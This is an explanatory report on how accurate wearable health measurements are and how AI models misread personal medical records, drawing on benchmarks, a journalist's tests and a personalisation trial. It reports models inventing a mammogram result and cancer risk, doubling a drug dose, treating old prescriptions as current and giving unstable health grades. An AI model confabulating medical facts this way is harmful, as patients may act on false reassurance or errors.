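Caserman and colleagues accept that the error they measured might have been smaller if volunteers had worn the watch for longer. They report that Apple's own validation found an average difference of only 1.2 to 1.4 points in people who took part for more than a year on average. Volunteers in the independent studies wore the watch for about a week or less.

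A six-point error in VO2 max can change what an assistant says about someone's health. Lambe and colleagues cite research in which each extra 3.5 points was associated with an 11% lower risk of death. An assistant that applied this relationship to a reading 6.25 points too low would overstate the person's risk by roughly a fifth.

### Skin tone, movement and missing data

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs green light, weakening the signal that reaches the sensor. Kostrna and colleagues cite simulations in which signal quality fell by up to 15% between the lightest and the darkest skin. Body weight had a larger effect, and signal quality fell by more than 60% between people of normal weight and those with severe obesity.

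It is less clear whether this makes heart-rate readings less accurate in practice. Kostrna and colleagues had 58 Hispanic adults ride a stationary bicycle wearing four brands of watch. Errors varied more among participants with a higher body mass index and among those with the darkest skin, but there were only four people in the latter group, and nobody had the darkest skin type on the standard scale. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* that earlier studies had mixed results and that none measured melanin.

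Movement can cause errors for any wearer by shifting the sensor against the skin, and hard exercise can disturb the signal even when the arms stay still. This matters for cardio fitness, which the watch has to estimate from heart rate during exercise.

Some devices skip readings when the signal is poor, which prevents some false numbers but leaves gaps in the data. Data can also go missing for other reasons. Staff in the Antwerp laboratory charged and synced every tracker, but they still lost all or part of the sleep data for 15 of 35 people wearing the Apple Watch and 18 of 43 wearing the Garmin. They lost no sleep data from the Withings watch.

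Gaps in the data can mislead an assistant even if every recorded number is right. Suppose someone sleeps six hours on each of five work nights and nine on each of two weekend nights, but wears the watch to bed only on work nights. An assistant that averages the recorded nights will report six hours. The true average is almost seven, so advice to sleep more may be unnecessary.

Researchers also know less about sick wearers than healthy ones. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (2026) notes that research on wearables tends to focus on healthy people. Both Apple Watch studies by Lambe's group excluded people with heart disease and people taking drugs that affect the heart. These people have good reason to ask an assistant about their heart data.

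### Bias, random error and trends

Bias is the average error, and random error is the scatter around that average. The deep-sleep results from Schyvens and colleagues show why both matter. Participants had on average 61 to 76 minutes of deep sleep, depending on which of them wore each device. (The Withings watch is missing from the table because it combines deep sleep with dreaming sleep.)

| Device | Average error in deep sleep (minutes) | Range expected to hold about 95% of errors (minutes) |
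|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Charge 5 | −2 | −66 to +62 |
| Fitbit Sense | −4 | −72 to +64 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | −25 | −86 to +36 |
| Whoop 4.0 | +31 | −30 to +93 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | +44 | −199 to +288 |

The Fitbit Charge 5 had almost no bias in measuring deep sleep, so it would give a good average for a large group. For one person on one night, it could be wrong by an hour in either direction, about as long as the deep sleep itself. The Whoop overestimated by half an hour on average, but its errors varied no more than the Fitbit's.

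A constant bias leaves a person's trend usable. If a watch always reads six points low, a rise from 34 to 37 still reflects a true rise of three points because the bias cancels out. Random error does not cancel out. If each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2, the error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a three-point rise could easily be chance. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not bias.

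The published error figures for cardio fitness estimates do not show how much of the error is constant for a given person. Someone whose heart naturally beats fast during exercise may get a low estimate every time. In a study that tests each person once, this constant error looks like random scatter, but it would not distort that person's trend over time. Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent test of how consistent the Apple Watch's estimates are over time. Apple's own tests found good consistency between estimates at least 28 days apart.

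A trend also becomes misleading if the bias changes, which can happen when a person switches devices. Garmin defines resting heart rate as the lowest 30-minute average in 24 hours, while Dial and colleagues took the Oura ring's figure to cover the whole night. A person who switches from the Garmin to the ring will probably see a higher resting heart rate, even if their heart hasn't changed. An assistant that looks for trends might message them about the increase.

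A software update to a device someone already owns can have the same effect. Apple introduced its VO2 max estimate in September 2017 and changed the algorithm in 2021, according to Lambe and colleagues. A long record may therefore combine figures from two methods.

Medication can also shift the bias. A beta blocker slows the heart, and the watch's software generally treats a slower heart rate during exercise as a sign of fitness, so a person who starts taking one may appear to get fitter. Personalised context could remove this error, because an assistant with access to the medication list could see that the improvement began in the same week as the drug and warn the user that it may not reflect better fitness.

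### How much weight one reading deserves

An extreme reading is often partly the result of an extreme error. If a watch gives someone a very low VO2 max, they are probably less fit than average, but the error has probably also gone downwards. The best estimate of the true value therefore lies between the reading and the average for similar people:

best estimate = group mean + k × (reading − group mean)

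k = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the standard deviation (SD) squared. The true variance measures how much people really differ, and the error variance measures how much random error the device adds. A perfect device has a k of 1, so its reading needs no adjustment. If a device's readings are almost all noise, k is close to 0 and the best guess is close to the group mean. The rule assumes that the device has no bias and that its errors do not depend on the true value.

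In an invented group with a mean of 40, a true SD of 8 and an error SD of 5, k is 64 ÷ (64 + 25), or 0.72. For a watch reading of 32, the best estimate is 40 + 0.72 × (32 − 40), or 34.2. If the watch also reads 13% low, the reading must first be corrected to 32 ÷ 0.87, or 36.8. With the same k, the best estimate is then 37.7, which is about two points below the group mean, compared with eight points for the original reading.

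The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation with real figures from the two Apple Watch studies by Lambe's group. They start with an imagined participant's reading of 40 and correct for the average underestimate in each study.

| Source of figures | Group mean | True SD | Error SD | k | Reading | Estimate without bias correction | Estimate with bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
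| Invented example | 40 | 8 | 5 | 0.72 | 32 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| Lambe and colleagues, 2025 | 49.35 | 7.79 | 6.22 | 0.61 | 40 | 43.6 | 47.3 |
| Lambe and colleagues, 2026 | 51.51 | 5.88 | 6.11 | 0.48 | 40 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

These values of k are approximate, partly because the errors may depend on fitness. In the 2025 study, the watch readings varied less than the laboratory values, with an SD of 6.3 against 7.8. Independent noise would have made them vary more, so Apple's software may already pull its estimates towards the average. Without the assumption of independence, k calculated from the published figures is 0.77 for that study and still 0.48 for the later one. It therefore seems reasonable to give a reading from this watch roughly half to three-quarters of the weight that a naive reader would give it.

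Averaging more readings can raise k, but only if their errors are independent. In the invented example, averaging four such readings cuts the error variance from 25 to about 6 and raises k to 0.91. If the watch makes the same error for this person every time, averaging does not reduce that error.

The choice of group also matters. The mean for fit young adults in Dublin would be a poor starting point for a 60-year-old office worker. An assistant that knows a user's age, sex and medical history can compare them with similar people, then weigh the wearable reading against the other evidence.

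### One heart, graded from F to B

ChatGPT does not seem to have done this when Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked it about his heart. KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* (2026) dates his column to 26 January 2026, when ChatGPT's health feature was still open only to people from a waiting list. The column also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

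Fowler connected 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements to ChatGPT, and first asked for recommendations and red flags. It advised him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. When he questioned this, it replied that the grades were a blunt reading of device data alone and that his medical records would allow a more useful score. After he connected them, the grade rose to a D.

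Fowler's doctor told him he did not deserve an F. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless".

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but based much of its verdict on the watch's estimate of VO2 max. It also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol said should not be the main factor. Fowler asked for a chart of his resting heart rate and noticed big swings whenever he had bought a new watch. Apple told him it keeps improving these measurements. ChatGPT treated the swings as information about his health, and a change of watch may also explain the increase it had flagged at the start.

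Fowler then asked for his grade again and got a C. Further attempts produced grades from F to B. In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of his age, sex or recent vital signs, or left out blood tests it had access to.

Claude, which he tested with the same kind of data, gave him a C for heart health and a D+ for VO2 max. When he repeated the question, its grades ranged from C to B−. Neither chatbot suggested testing for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, but his doctor ordered that test after deciding to recheck his blood fats. Both chatbots refused to estimate the age at which he would die, which the data could not show, but they still graded his heart health.

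OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and said it was working to make answers more stable before the wider launch. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary, and that Claude can offer general context for health data but not personalised clinical analysis. Both companies said their products do not replace doctors or make diagnoses.

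The swings are the most telling result, because even a reader without medical training can see that an F and a B cannot both be right for the same heart. The underlying data were the same, so the swings cannot be due to errors in the watch and must have arisen when ChatGPT selected or interpreted the data. A VO2 max estimate that was too low would instead have lowered every grade that relied on it. Fowler's grades may therefore have combined a bias from the watch with random error from the model.

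The test does not show whether his medical records helped. The grade rose from F to D after he connected them, but it later varied by more than that with no new data. He also did not ask for a grade without personal data, so there is no generic answer for comparison. Letter grades for heart health have no agreed definition, so it is hard to say how wrong a C was.

Fowler did find ChatGPT useful for plotting his data and for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Judging by the error figures, this may be because a large change over several years can still be visible despite a moderate bias in the step counts, while a grade requires the counts themselves to be accurate.

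Fowler's experience alone cannot show how often such errors happen. In the same week, Amy Gleason, a US health official, described how ChatGPT Health had worked for her daughter, who has a rare disease. According to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026), the daughter's experience of its accuracy was the opposite of Fowler's. Both cases predate the wide launch in July, so neither shows how the current version performs.

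To measure an error rate, researchers would need many wearers with laboratory fitness measurements, and would have to ask the model the same question several times for each wearer. They could use the watch's estimate in some runs and the laboratory value in others to separate the watch's errors from the model's. Runs without personal data would show whether the personalised answers were better than generic ones.

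## How models misread the personal data they are given

Fowler's grades ranged from F to B on the same watch data, so some of the error came from the chatbot itself. Researchers can test for such errors by giving a model a record whose contents they know and comparing its answers with that record. Of the studies below, only the one by Sayres and colleagues varied personalisation. The others tested how well models find and interpret data. No patient acted on any of the answers, so these studies measure how often answers are wrong but not how often people follow wrong answers.

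### How much a record improves the answer

Sayres and colleagues used 2,257 questions of three kinds: short web searches, questions based on common chatbot queries, and questions patients had asked when phoning their care team. They paired these with the de-identified records of 1,945 US patients. For the web searches, they used software to keep only pairs in which the patient could plausibly have asked the question.

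Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question three times, first with no record, then with a summary of the patient's age, sex, conditions and medications, and then with the full clinical notes. The summaries averaged 269 words and the notes almost 13,000. A language model rated all the answers, and clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions. Their average ratings for helpfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, were as follows.

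| Rater | No record | Summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Automatic grader, same 95 questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Automatic grader, all 2,257 questions | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The clinicians found personalised answers clearly more helpful, but the full notes gave no significant benefit over the summary. A user who typed in a short list of conditions and medications might therefore get most of the benefit without connecting a record.

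The grader's ratings agreed with the clinicians' for the generic answers but were far higher for the personalised ones. This may be partly because its instructions said to give a low rating to any answer that was safe but "entirely generic". The clinicians' ratings are a better guide to the size of the gain.

Even those results may slightly overstate the benefit of personalising the answers. When the model had a record, it also received a long prompt telling it to answer directly, explain its reasoning and consider other diagnoses. Without a record it received only the question, so some of the gain could have come from the prompt. Sayres and colleagues also tried giving the model more guidance without a record and saw only modest improvements, so most of the gain probably came from the patient data.

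The benefit can be large. In one case, a woman 13 weeks pregnant, whose record listed a threatened miscarriage, was matched with the question "How can I stop feeling dizzy?" The generic answer listed warning signs such as chest pain and a severe headache, but not vaginal bleeding. The answer based on her summary said that the dizziness could be a sign of blood loss and that she should seek care immediately if the bleeding increased.

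It is less clear whether the record made answers safer. The paper reports no significant change in the clinicians' safety and accuracy ratings, but its results show a significant improvement in the rating for likelihood of harm, where a higher score is safer, from 0.77 with no record to 0.90 with full notes (p = 0.034). The other safety ratings also improved, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Ninety-five questions are too few to settle the matter, since a serious error that occurs in one answer in a hundred would appear about once on average.

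### More data, different errors

To count specific misreadings, Sayres and colleagues had an automatic grader compare each personalised answer with the patient's record. By this count, full notes reduced some kinds of error and increased others in answers to the phone-call questions.

| Error flagged by the automatic grader | Summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading when something happened | 4.75% | 6.33% |
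| Missing a contradiction | 1.31% | 3.17% |
| Stating a personal detail not supported by the record | 3.33% | 1.83% |
| Failing to focus on the most relevant facts | 1.54% | 0.58% |
| Failing to notice that important data were missing | 1.19% | 0.83% |
| Ignoring a safety constraint, such as an allergy | 0.83% | 0.83% |

A model given only a summary lacks many facts and sometimes invents them. Full notes supply more of those facts, but they also contain years of outdated prescriptions and test results, which the model can mistake for the latest ones.

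Across all three kinds of question, the paper reports timing errors in 2.79% of answers with a summary and 5.74% with full notes. It also gives counts of 69 and 162 answers, which would be 3.1% and 7.2% of 2,257, so the exact rates are uncertain. Either way, full notes at least doubled the rate.

An error rate of 5.74% can still affect many users. If timing errors were independent, someone who asked twelve questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one. The errors probably aren't independent, because a confusing record will cause repeated errors for the same person, while someone with a short, tidy record may never see one.

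### Old data read as current

Many timing errors came from the model treating the past as the present. In one case, a user asked about the results of a culture taken the previous Saturday, in November. The model correctly replied that the results were not in the record. But it then attributed the culture to an abscess from August and said the user was currently taking the antibiotic prescribed for it, though that course would have ended months earlier.

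Another patient broke her hip in May, and the hospital changed her blood-pressure drugs. Later notes showed that she was back on her old drugs by June. When she asked in July whether she needed blood tests before her next appointment, the model described the hospital's drugs as her current treatment and suggested that the change might be a reason for new tests.

The model can also get date arithmetic wrong. When a pregnant woman asked whether she could take sinus medication, the answer put her at 18 to 19 weeks. Her record contained two conflicting estimates, which would have put her at about 11 weeks or almost 17. The answer matched neither estimate and did not mention the conflict.

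The model made these mistakes even though the prompt specified that the notes were in chronological order and that the question was about the present. However, users can check for many of them. A pregnant woman usually knows roughly how many weeks along she is, and someone who takes two blood-pressure pills each morning can compare the names on the boxes with those in the answer.

### Invented results and a doubled dose

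Confabulations are harder to catch because they often supply information the user doesn't have. One user asked for her mammogram results and what they meant for her cancer risk. Her summary contained no mammogram, but Gemini reported a negative result from three days earlier, described the density of her breast tissue, and gave her a 10-year cancer risk of 2.1%, compared with an average of 3.5% for her age. It advised her to continue routine yearly screening.

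With the full notes, the same model replied that the record contained no results, that her mammogram was overdue, and that her sister had been diagnosed with breast cancer at 43. The invented answer would have reassured a woman who had a family history of the disease and may not have had the test.

This answer looks grounded because it includes a date, a standard radiology category and a percentage. A user who had recently had a mammogram could not tell that the result was false without checking her record. Sayres and colleagues found that the model tended to invent a whole diagnostic history when it had only the summary and was asked for specific results. A partly connected record could create the same conditions if it held enough data for a personal answer but lacked the test the user asked about.

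Models can also misstate data that is in the record. One record listed 150 mg tablets, with two to be taken twice a day, for a daily total of 600 mg. The model copied the instructions correctly but gave the daily total as 1,200 mg, which it called "a common regimen" for certain seizure drugs. The user was worried about the medications of a sister who had just had a seizure. In another answer, the model dated an ultrasound finding to June 2019 instead of June 2023.

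### Contradictions and impossible values

Medical records contain mistakes and conflicting entries, and Gemini sometimes failed to check whether the data made sense. Sayres and colleagues describe answers that overlooked a mismatch between the physical examination and the reported symptoms, or two different stages recorded for the same disease.

Two correct entries in a record can also conflict, and a model can use both without recognising the problem. A patient asked about symptoms that suggested bronchitis, and the model noted the most important facts in her record, a history of blood clots and her use of a combined contraceptive pill. It reasonably used both to advise her to see someone in person. But clinicians were concerned that she was taking the pill at all, since it can raise the risk of another clot, and the answer didn't mention this.

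The model also accepted physically impossible changes in height and weight. If a clinic entered a weight of 176 pounds in a field meant for kilograms, a patient 1.75 metres tall would appear to have a body mass index of 57 instead of 26. An assistant that trusted the figure might recommend treatment for severe obesity, or calculate a drug dose for someone more than twice the patient's weight. Comparing the entry with the patient's previous weight would show that something was wrong.

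### Reasoning that stops at the known conditions

The answer about skin redness offered only explanations that fitted the patient's history, and clinicians saw the same narrowing in a few answers based on full notes. One user asked for instructions after a shave biopsy, in which a doctor removes a thin slice of skin for testing. The model assumed the user meant a biopsy from three years earlier, because that was the one in the record. The clinicians thought the user more likely meant a newer biopsy, because the record showed later visits.

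The study gives no rate for this error. The grader's instructions described one criterion as "tunnel vision", but it covered answers that kept repeating the same personal details, not answers that overlooked other diagnoses. The grader flagged fewer than 0.4% of answers on this criterion. An answer that mentioned the patient's dermatitis only once could pass and still miss an infection.

Sometimes the model made the opposite mistake and failed to use the data it was given. It recommended physical therapy to a patient who had already given it up because it "got expensive", and some of its advice did not account for a patient's pregnancy or hospice care. Clinicians also noticed that it answered a question about syphilis symptoms without mentioning a possible exposure noted in the user's record.

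### When a search misses the data

In the Google study, the model received the summary or notes directly. Consumer assistants may instead have to search a much larger collection of data, and they can misread a record by looking in the wrong place. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,931 questions about individual hospital patients, whose data were in the FHIR format. A patient's full record averaged about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too many for the models to read at once.

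The best system answered 50% of the questions correctly. It used o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, and could search repeatedly and write code to analyse the results. Newer models may do much better, but the errors are still useful to study because they come from the structure of the data.

In one question, the model had to count how many times a patient's output from an ostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen, had been recorded since a certain date. The right answer was 68. The model searched the patient's procedures, but the hospital had filed these entries as observations, so the model found none and answered 0. In another question, it had to count how many times a patient had been prescribed famotidine, a drug for stomach acid, during their last hospital stay. It found the right prescriptions but not the drug's name, which was in a separate entry linked to each one. It again answered 0,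 but the right answer was 1.

A user told "You have no record of taking this drug" can easily mistake this for a fact about their health, because it sounds like the result of a thorough search even when the search was not thorough. But a designer can't treat every empty result as a failure, because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions was empty.

Lee and colleagues found that even when the system had retrieved all the necessary data, its answers were more often wrong if it had also retrieved a lot of irrelevant data. The system also needed a way to process the data. When o4-mini could search repeatedly but not run code, it retrieved 71% of the relevant entries, on average, but answered only 20% of the questions correctly. With code, it retrieved 68% of the entries and answered 50% of the questions correctly.

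### Questions that assume something false

The woman who asked for her mammogram results assumed that her record contained some. People often build such assumptions into their questions, and a model that accepts a false one will give an answer that the record doesn't support. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using pairs of questions about a database of 365,000 hospital patients. One question in each pair can be answered from the records, and the other differs in a single condition that makes it unanswerable.

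For example, models were asked for the earliest potassium result from a patient's second hospital stay, when doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The answer was 4.3. The paired question was the same except that it described the *first* stay as the one with atrial fibrillation. The patient had no such diagnosis during that stay, so the right response was to abstain. To score a point, a model also had to retrieve evidence showing why the question had no answer.

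The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can spot a false entry in a record, because the researchers changed only the questions, not the database. They describe the benchmark as a test of reasoning over noisy records, but by "noise" they mean the unanswerable questions.

On average, seven large models answered 62.2% of the supported questions correctly but handled only 37.9% of the unsupported ones correctly. Half the questions concerned groups of patients, and many of those tested whether models would withhold any result based on fewer than five patients, a privacy rule that has little to do with personal advice. On questions about single patients, which are more relevant here, the models averaged 76.8% for supported questions and 49.5% for unsupported ones, so they did better on both but the gap was slightly wider.

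| Model | All questions: supported | All questions: unsupported | Single patient: supported | Single patient: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 94.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 88.5% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 97.2% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 93.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 56.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 76.2% | 35.7% |
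| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 31.3% | 10.5% |

Models that were good at finding answers were not always good at noticing when there was none. Kimi K2.5 had the best score on supported questions about single patients, at 97.2%, and would have ranked first on a test with only answerable questions. However, it was well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on unsupported questions about single patients.

GPT-4.1 abstained on 80.6% of the unsupported questions, but it had retrieved evidence that justified abstaining in only about a third of those cases. A model that often abstains without good reason may also withhold answers that the record does support.

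GPT-5.4 was worst at recognising unsupported questions when every entry it needed was in the record but the entries did not fit together as the question required. It handled 43.2% of these correctly, compared with 58.3% when a whole entry was missing and 65.8% when a value was missing or contradicted the question. One question asked for the dose in the second insulin entry of a hospital stay, but the record showed that staff had not given that dose. GPT-5.4 retrieved the complete list of insulin entries, then skipped to the next entry and reported the 2 units given then.

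The scoring was strict, and some of the failures would not have misled a careful reader. In the potassium case, GPT-5.4 gave the result from the second stay, but its explanation stated that the first stay had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. A doctor reading it might have found this more useful than a refusal, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because the correct response was to leave the answer blank. These models would therefore probably mislead people less often than the scores imply.

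A more serious limitation is that the benchmark always treats the record as correct and the question as wrong. In consumer health the reverse is often true, because patients know things that aren't in their records. If Ruth asked what she could take for her back now that she was off apixaban, her question would contradict her record, but she would be right. An assistant that had learned to always trust the record would handle her question badly. It would do better to point out the conflict and ask her which is correct, which is one of Sayres and colleagues' criteria for a good answer.

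### The same question asked again

A model that gets an answer right once may get it wrong the next time, as Fowler found with his grades. Qiao and colleagues ran several models four times on every question. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of the questions but all four times on only 44.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with 83.9% and 58.3%.

Because of this instability, a user or researcher who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer is typical. Asking again can reveal a problem if the answers differ, but agreement is only weak evidence that the model read the data correctly, because it can misread the same entry the same way each time.

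Longer tasks give models more chances to make errors. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks based on real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Models had to find and interpret the relevant data, order tests or drugs, and write up their work, which took an average of 27 actions per task in the record system. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, the newer Opus 4.7 completed 29%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. When GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times, it succeeded all three times on only 28% of them.

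These figures don't mean that half of a chatbot's answers to patients are wrong. The tasks were doctors' work, and each had an average of 6.7 checkpoints. If a model had to pass every checkpoint and had the same independent chance of passing each one, a 46% success rate would mean that it passed each about 89% of the time. A question about one drug may involve only one or two checkpoints. But a request to review a whole medical history and plan what to do next is much closer to Liu and colleagues' tasks, and connecting a record encourages patients to make such requests.

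None of the models in these benchmarks is still the newest from its developer, so the scores are better evidence of which errors are hard to avoid than of how often current assistants make them.

### Telling models to check, and training them to

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to check whether the record contains evidence for the requested information. Qiao and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompt. On questions without such evidence, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 6.1 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 3.2, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, and most of the failures remained.

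Training worked much better. The researchers first trained smaller open models on examples of successful work by stronger ones, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. Qwen3-14B, which is far smaller than the commercial models, started at 12.1% on supported questions and 5.9% on unsupported ones. It reached 42.4% and 34.7% after the first stage, and 70.4% and 62.6% after the second. Its final score on unsupported questions was higher than any of the seven large models had achieved without such training.

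The comparison somewhat favours Qwen3-14B over the large models, because it had been trained on the same database and on similar tasks. Some of the skill carried over to other tests. After a different form of reinforcement learning, its score rose from 35.4% to 51.2% on one outside set of questions about medical records, but only from 6.8% to 9.0% on a harder set.

In a separate experiment, Qiao and colleagues varied the mix of examples used to train another small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples at a time. When all the examples had answers, the model scored 35.4% on supported questions but only 1.1% on unsupported ones. When none had answers, it scored 51.8% on unsupported questions and got every supported question wrong. An even mix gave about 30% on both. A developer who trains a health assistant only on questions that the record can answer may therefore teach it to answer even when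 the record doesn't support an answer.

More training did not always improve both skills. One method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on unsupported questions from 31.8% to 45.2% but cut its score on supported ones from 52.5% to 25.3%. Reporting only how often the model correctly abstains could make this look like progress, even though the model had become much less useful to people whose records contained the answer.

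### A model that corrects its own answers

Sayres and colleagues tried a third approach, which repairs the model's answers without changing the model. The automatic grader checked each answer against the record. If it found a problem, another program revised the answer, and the grader checked it again. Among answers based on full notes, timing errors fell from 162 to 4, missed contradictions from 66 to 10, and ignored safety constraints from 15 to 4.

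Grounding errors, which include confabulations, fell less. The paper's table shows a drop from 57 to 23, or 60%, although its discussion gives the figure as 89%. Mistakes about how urgently the patient needed care went from 4 to 3, but these numbers are too small to show much.

The main weakness of this test is that the same grader flagged the errors and judged the repairs. The paper reports no clinician ratings of the revised answers. A revision could pass the grader's check without making the answer more accurate, for instance by dropping the sentence the grader had flagged. Errors the grader missed the first time also stayed in the answers uncounted.

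Random grading mistakes alone could produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of 2,000 sound answers, or 100 answers. If it graded those 100 again, unchanged, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag only about five. The error count would fall by 95% although nothing had improved. Nobody knows how much of the reported drop arose this way, but clinicians could find out by rating the original and revised answers without knowing which were which.

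Sayres and colleagues used the loop to test whether software could detect and fix such errors at all, not as a finished safeguard. The timing results suggest that it often can. The record contained the dates the model needed, so a second reading had a good chance of finding them.

A second reading cannot help when the record is wrong. Ruth stopped taking apixaban in March, but her medication list and three clinical notes still show her taking it. A grader that checks answers against those documents should approve an answer that warns her about the drug. If Ruth had told the assistant that she stopped, and the grader saw only her record, the grader might even reject a correct answer.

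## Whether personalised answers raise trust and reliance

If every document an assistant can read wrongly lists Ruth's apixaban as current, only Ruth can stop the error. Personalisation would make her less likely to do so if a mention of her prescription made her more willing to follow the assistant's advice.

The studies below cover this last step, in which someone reads an answer, judges the adviser and decides what to do. Several varied personalisation by giving a model information about some users and not others. None gave the model medical records, and only one counted how often people accepted suggestions the researchers had chosen because they were wrong.

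### Reasons for more trust and for less

People have more reason to read an answer closely when it is about them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a theory that personal relevance makes people think harder about a message, which can make it more convincing. Relevant advice is also easier to act on. For example, someone with a bad knee is more likely to take up swimming than running.

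Personal details also look like a sign of effort. A doctor who mentions a patient's test result from March has presumably read the file, so the patient has some reason to think the rest of the advice is careful too. Mentioning the same result takes a model almost no extra computation, so it is much weaker evidence that the rest of the advice is careful. People who judge chatbots as they judge doctors will therefore trust chatbots too much.

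Users may also warm to an adviser that seems to know them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which some chatbots had access to past conversations. Users saw these chatbots as more of a friend and less of a tool, but did not find them more likeable or engaging.

However, personal details can feel intrusive. Someone who asks about sleep and gets a reply that mentions an old miscarriage may wonder what else the assistant has read, and so resist its advice. Psychologists call this kind of resistance reactance.

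Personal details also give users more chances to catch a mistake than a generic answer does. If an assistant is wrong about the apixaban Ruth takes, she has a reason to doubt everything else it tells her, and people do learn from feedback that an adviser is wrong.

Caffier and colleagues tested a mild version of this with appeals for cancer charities. They sorted US participants into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, then showed each person six short posts. Some posts were generic, some suited the person's own group, and some suited the opposite group. An older, religious, right-wing man, for example, might see a post aimed at young, left-wing, non-religious women. Participants could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Mismatched posts did worse than generic ones in the first experiment, with 658 people, and well-matched posts did better than generic ones in the second, with 642.

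The researchers did not tell participants that the posts were tailored, so a reader could dislike a mismatched post without recognising it as a mistake about them. The mistake is much more obvious when an assistant names the wrong drug.

### Five days of relationship advice

In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the most direct test of whether personalisation raises trust and reliance. Their randomised trial assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot kept nothing between sessions. The memory chatbot received a running summary of the participant's earlier conversations. The survey chatbot received a profile that another model wrote from the participant's answers to an intake survey.

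All participants filled in the survey, whichever chatbot they later used. It took a median of 26 minutes and included questions on personality, values, politics, diet, recent life events and long-term goals. They then talked to their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, each time about a set topic, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the drop-out rate did not differ significantly between groups. The analysis covers 992 people.

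After the last session, participants had to list unusual uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised ten cents for each plausible use, up to twenty uses, plus two dollars if all twenty were plausible. In the end they paid everyone the full bonus. Participants could open a window containing twenty suggestions from an AI and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as scratching lottery tickets, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a person submitted.

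The table compares the memory and survey groups with the control group. A q-value is a p-value corrected for the number of tests. The p-values are uncorrected and come from exploratory analyses.

| Outcome | Memory group | Survey group |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot knew them and tailored its answers | +0.80 (p < 0.001) | +0.94 (p < 0.001) |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.12 (q = 0.67) | +0.17 (q = 0.65) |
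| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.48 (p = 0.027) | +0.28 (p = 0.20) |
| Stated uptake of the chatbot's advice, first session | −0.34 (p = 0.003) | −0.39 (p < 0.001) |
| Perceived competence, first session | −0.03 (p = 0.81) | +0.01 (p = 0.97) |
| Creepiness | −0.19 (p = 0.15) | −0.06 (p = 0.64) |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not lead them to accept significantly more impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average than the control group (d = 0.17). If this difference is real, it is good news, because it would mean that people relied more on good advice without relying more on bad advice.

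The apparent difference between memory's effects on plausible and impossible suggestions may not be real. One of the paper's checks covers 71 model terms across 16 outcomes, so three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if nothing in the study had any effect. The reported standard errors also give wide 95% intervals for the memory group, from 0.1 to 0.9 extra plausible suggestions and from −0.3 to 0.5 extra impossible ones. The intervals overlap enough that memory could have raised both by the same amount.

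Trust grew over the five days, but personalisation had little effect on the increase. Perceived competence rose by 0.14 points per session in all three groups, or a little over half a point from the first session to the last. Perceived usefulness and closeness rose by similar amounts. Personalisation did not significantly change any of these trends, or how friendly, kind and pleasant people found the chatbot. Daily use alone may therefore increase a user's trust in a health assistant, regardless of whether it has their records or gives good advice.

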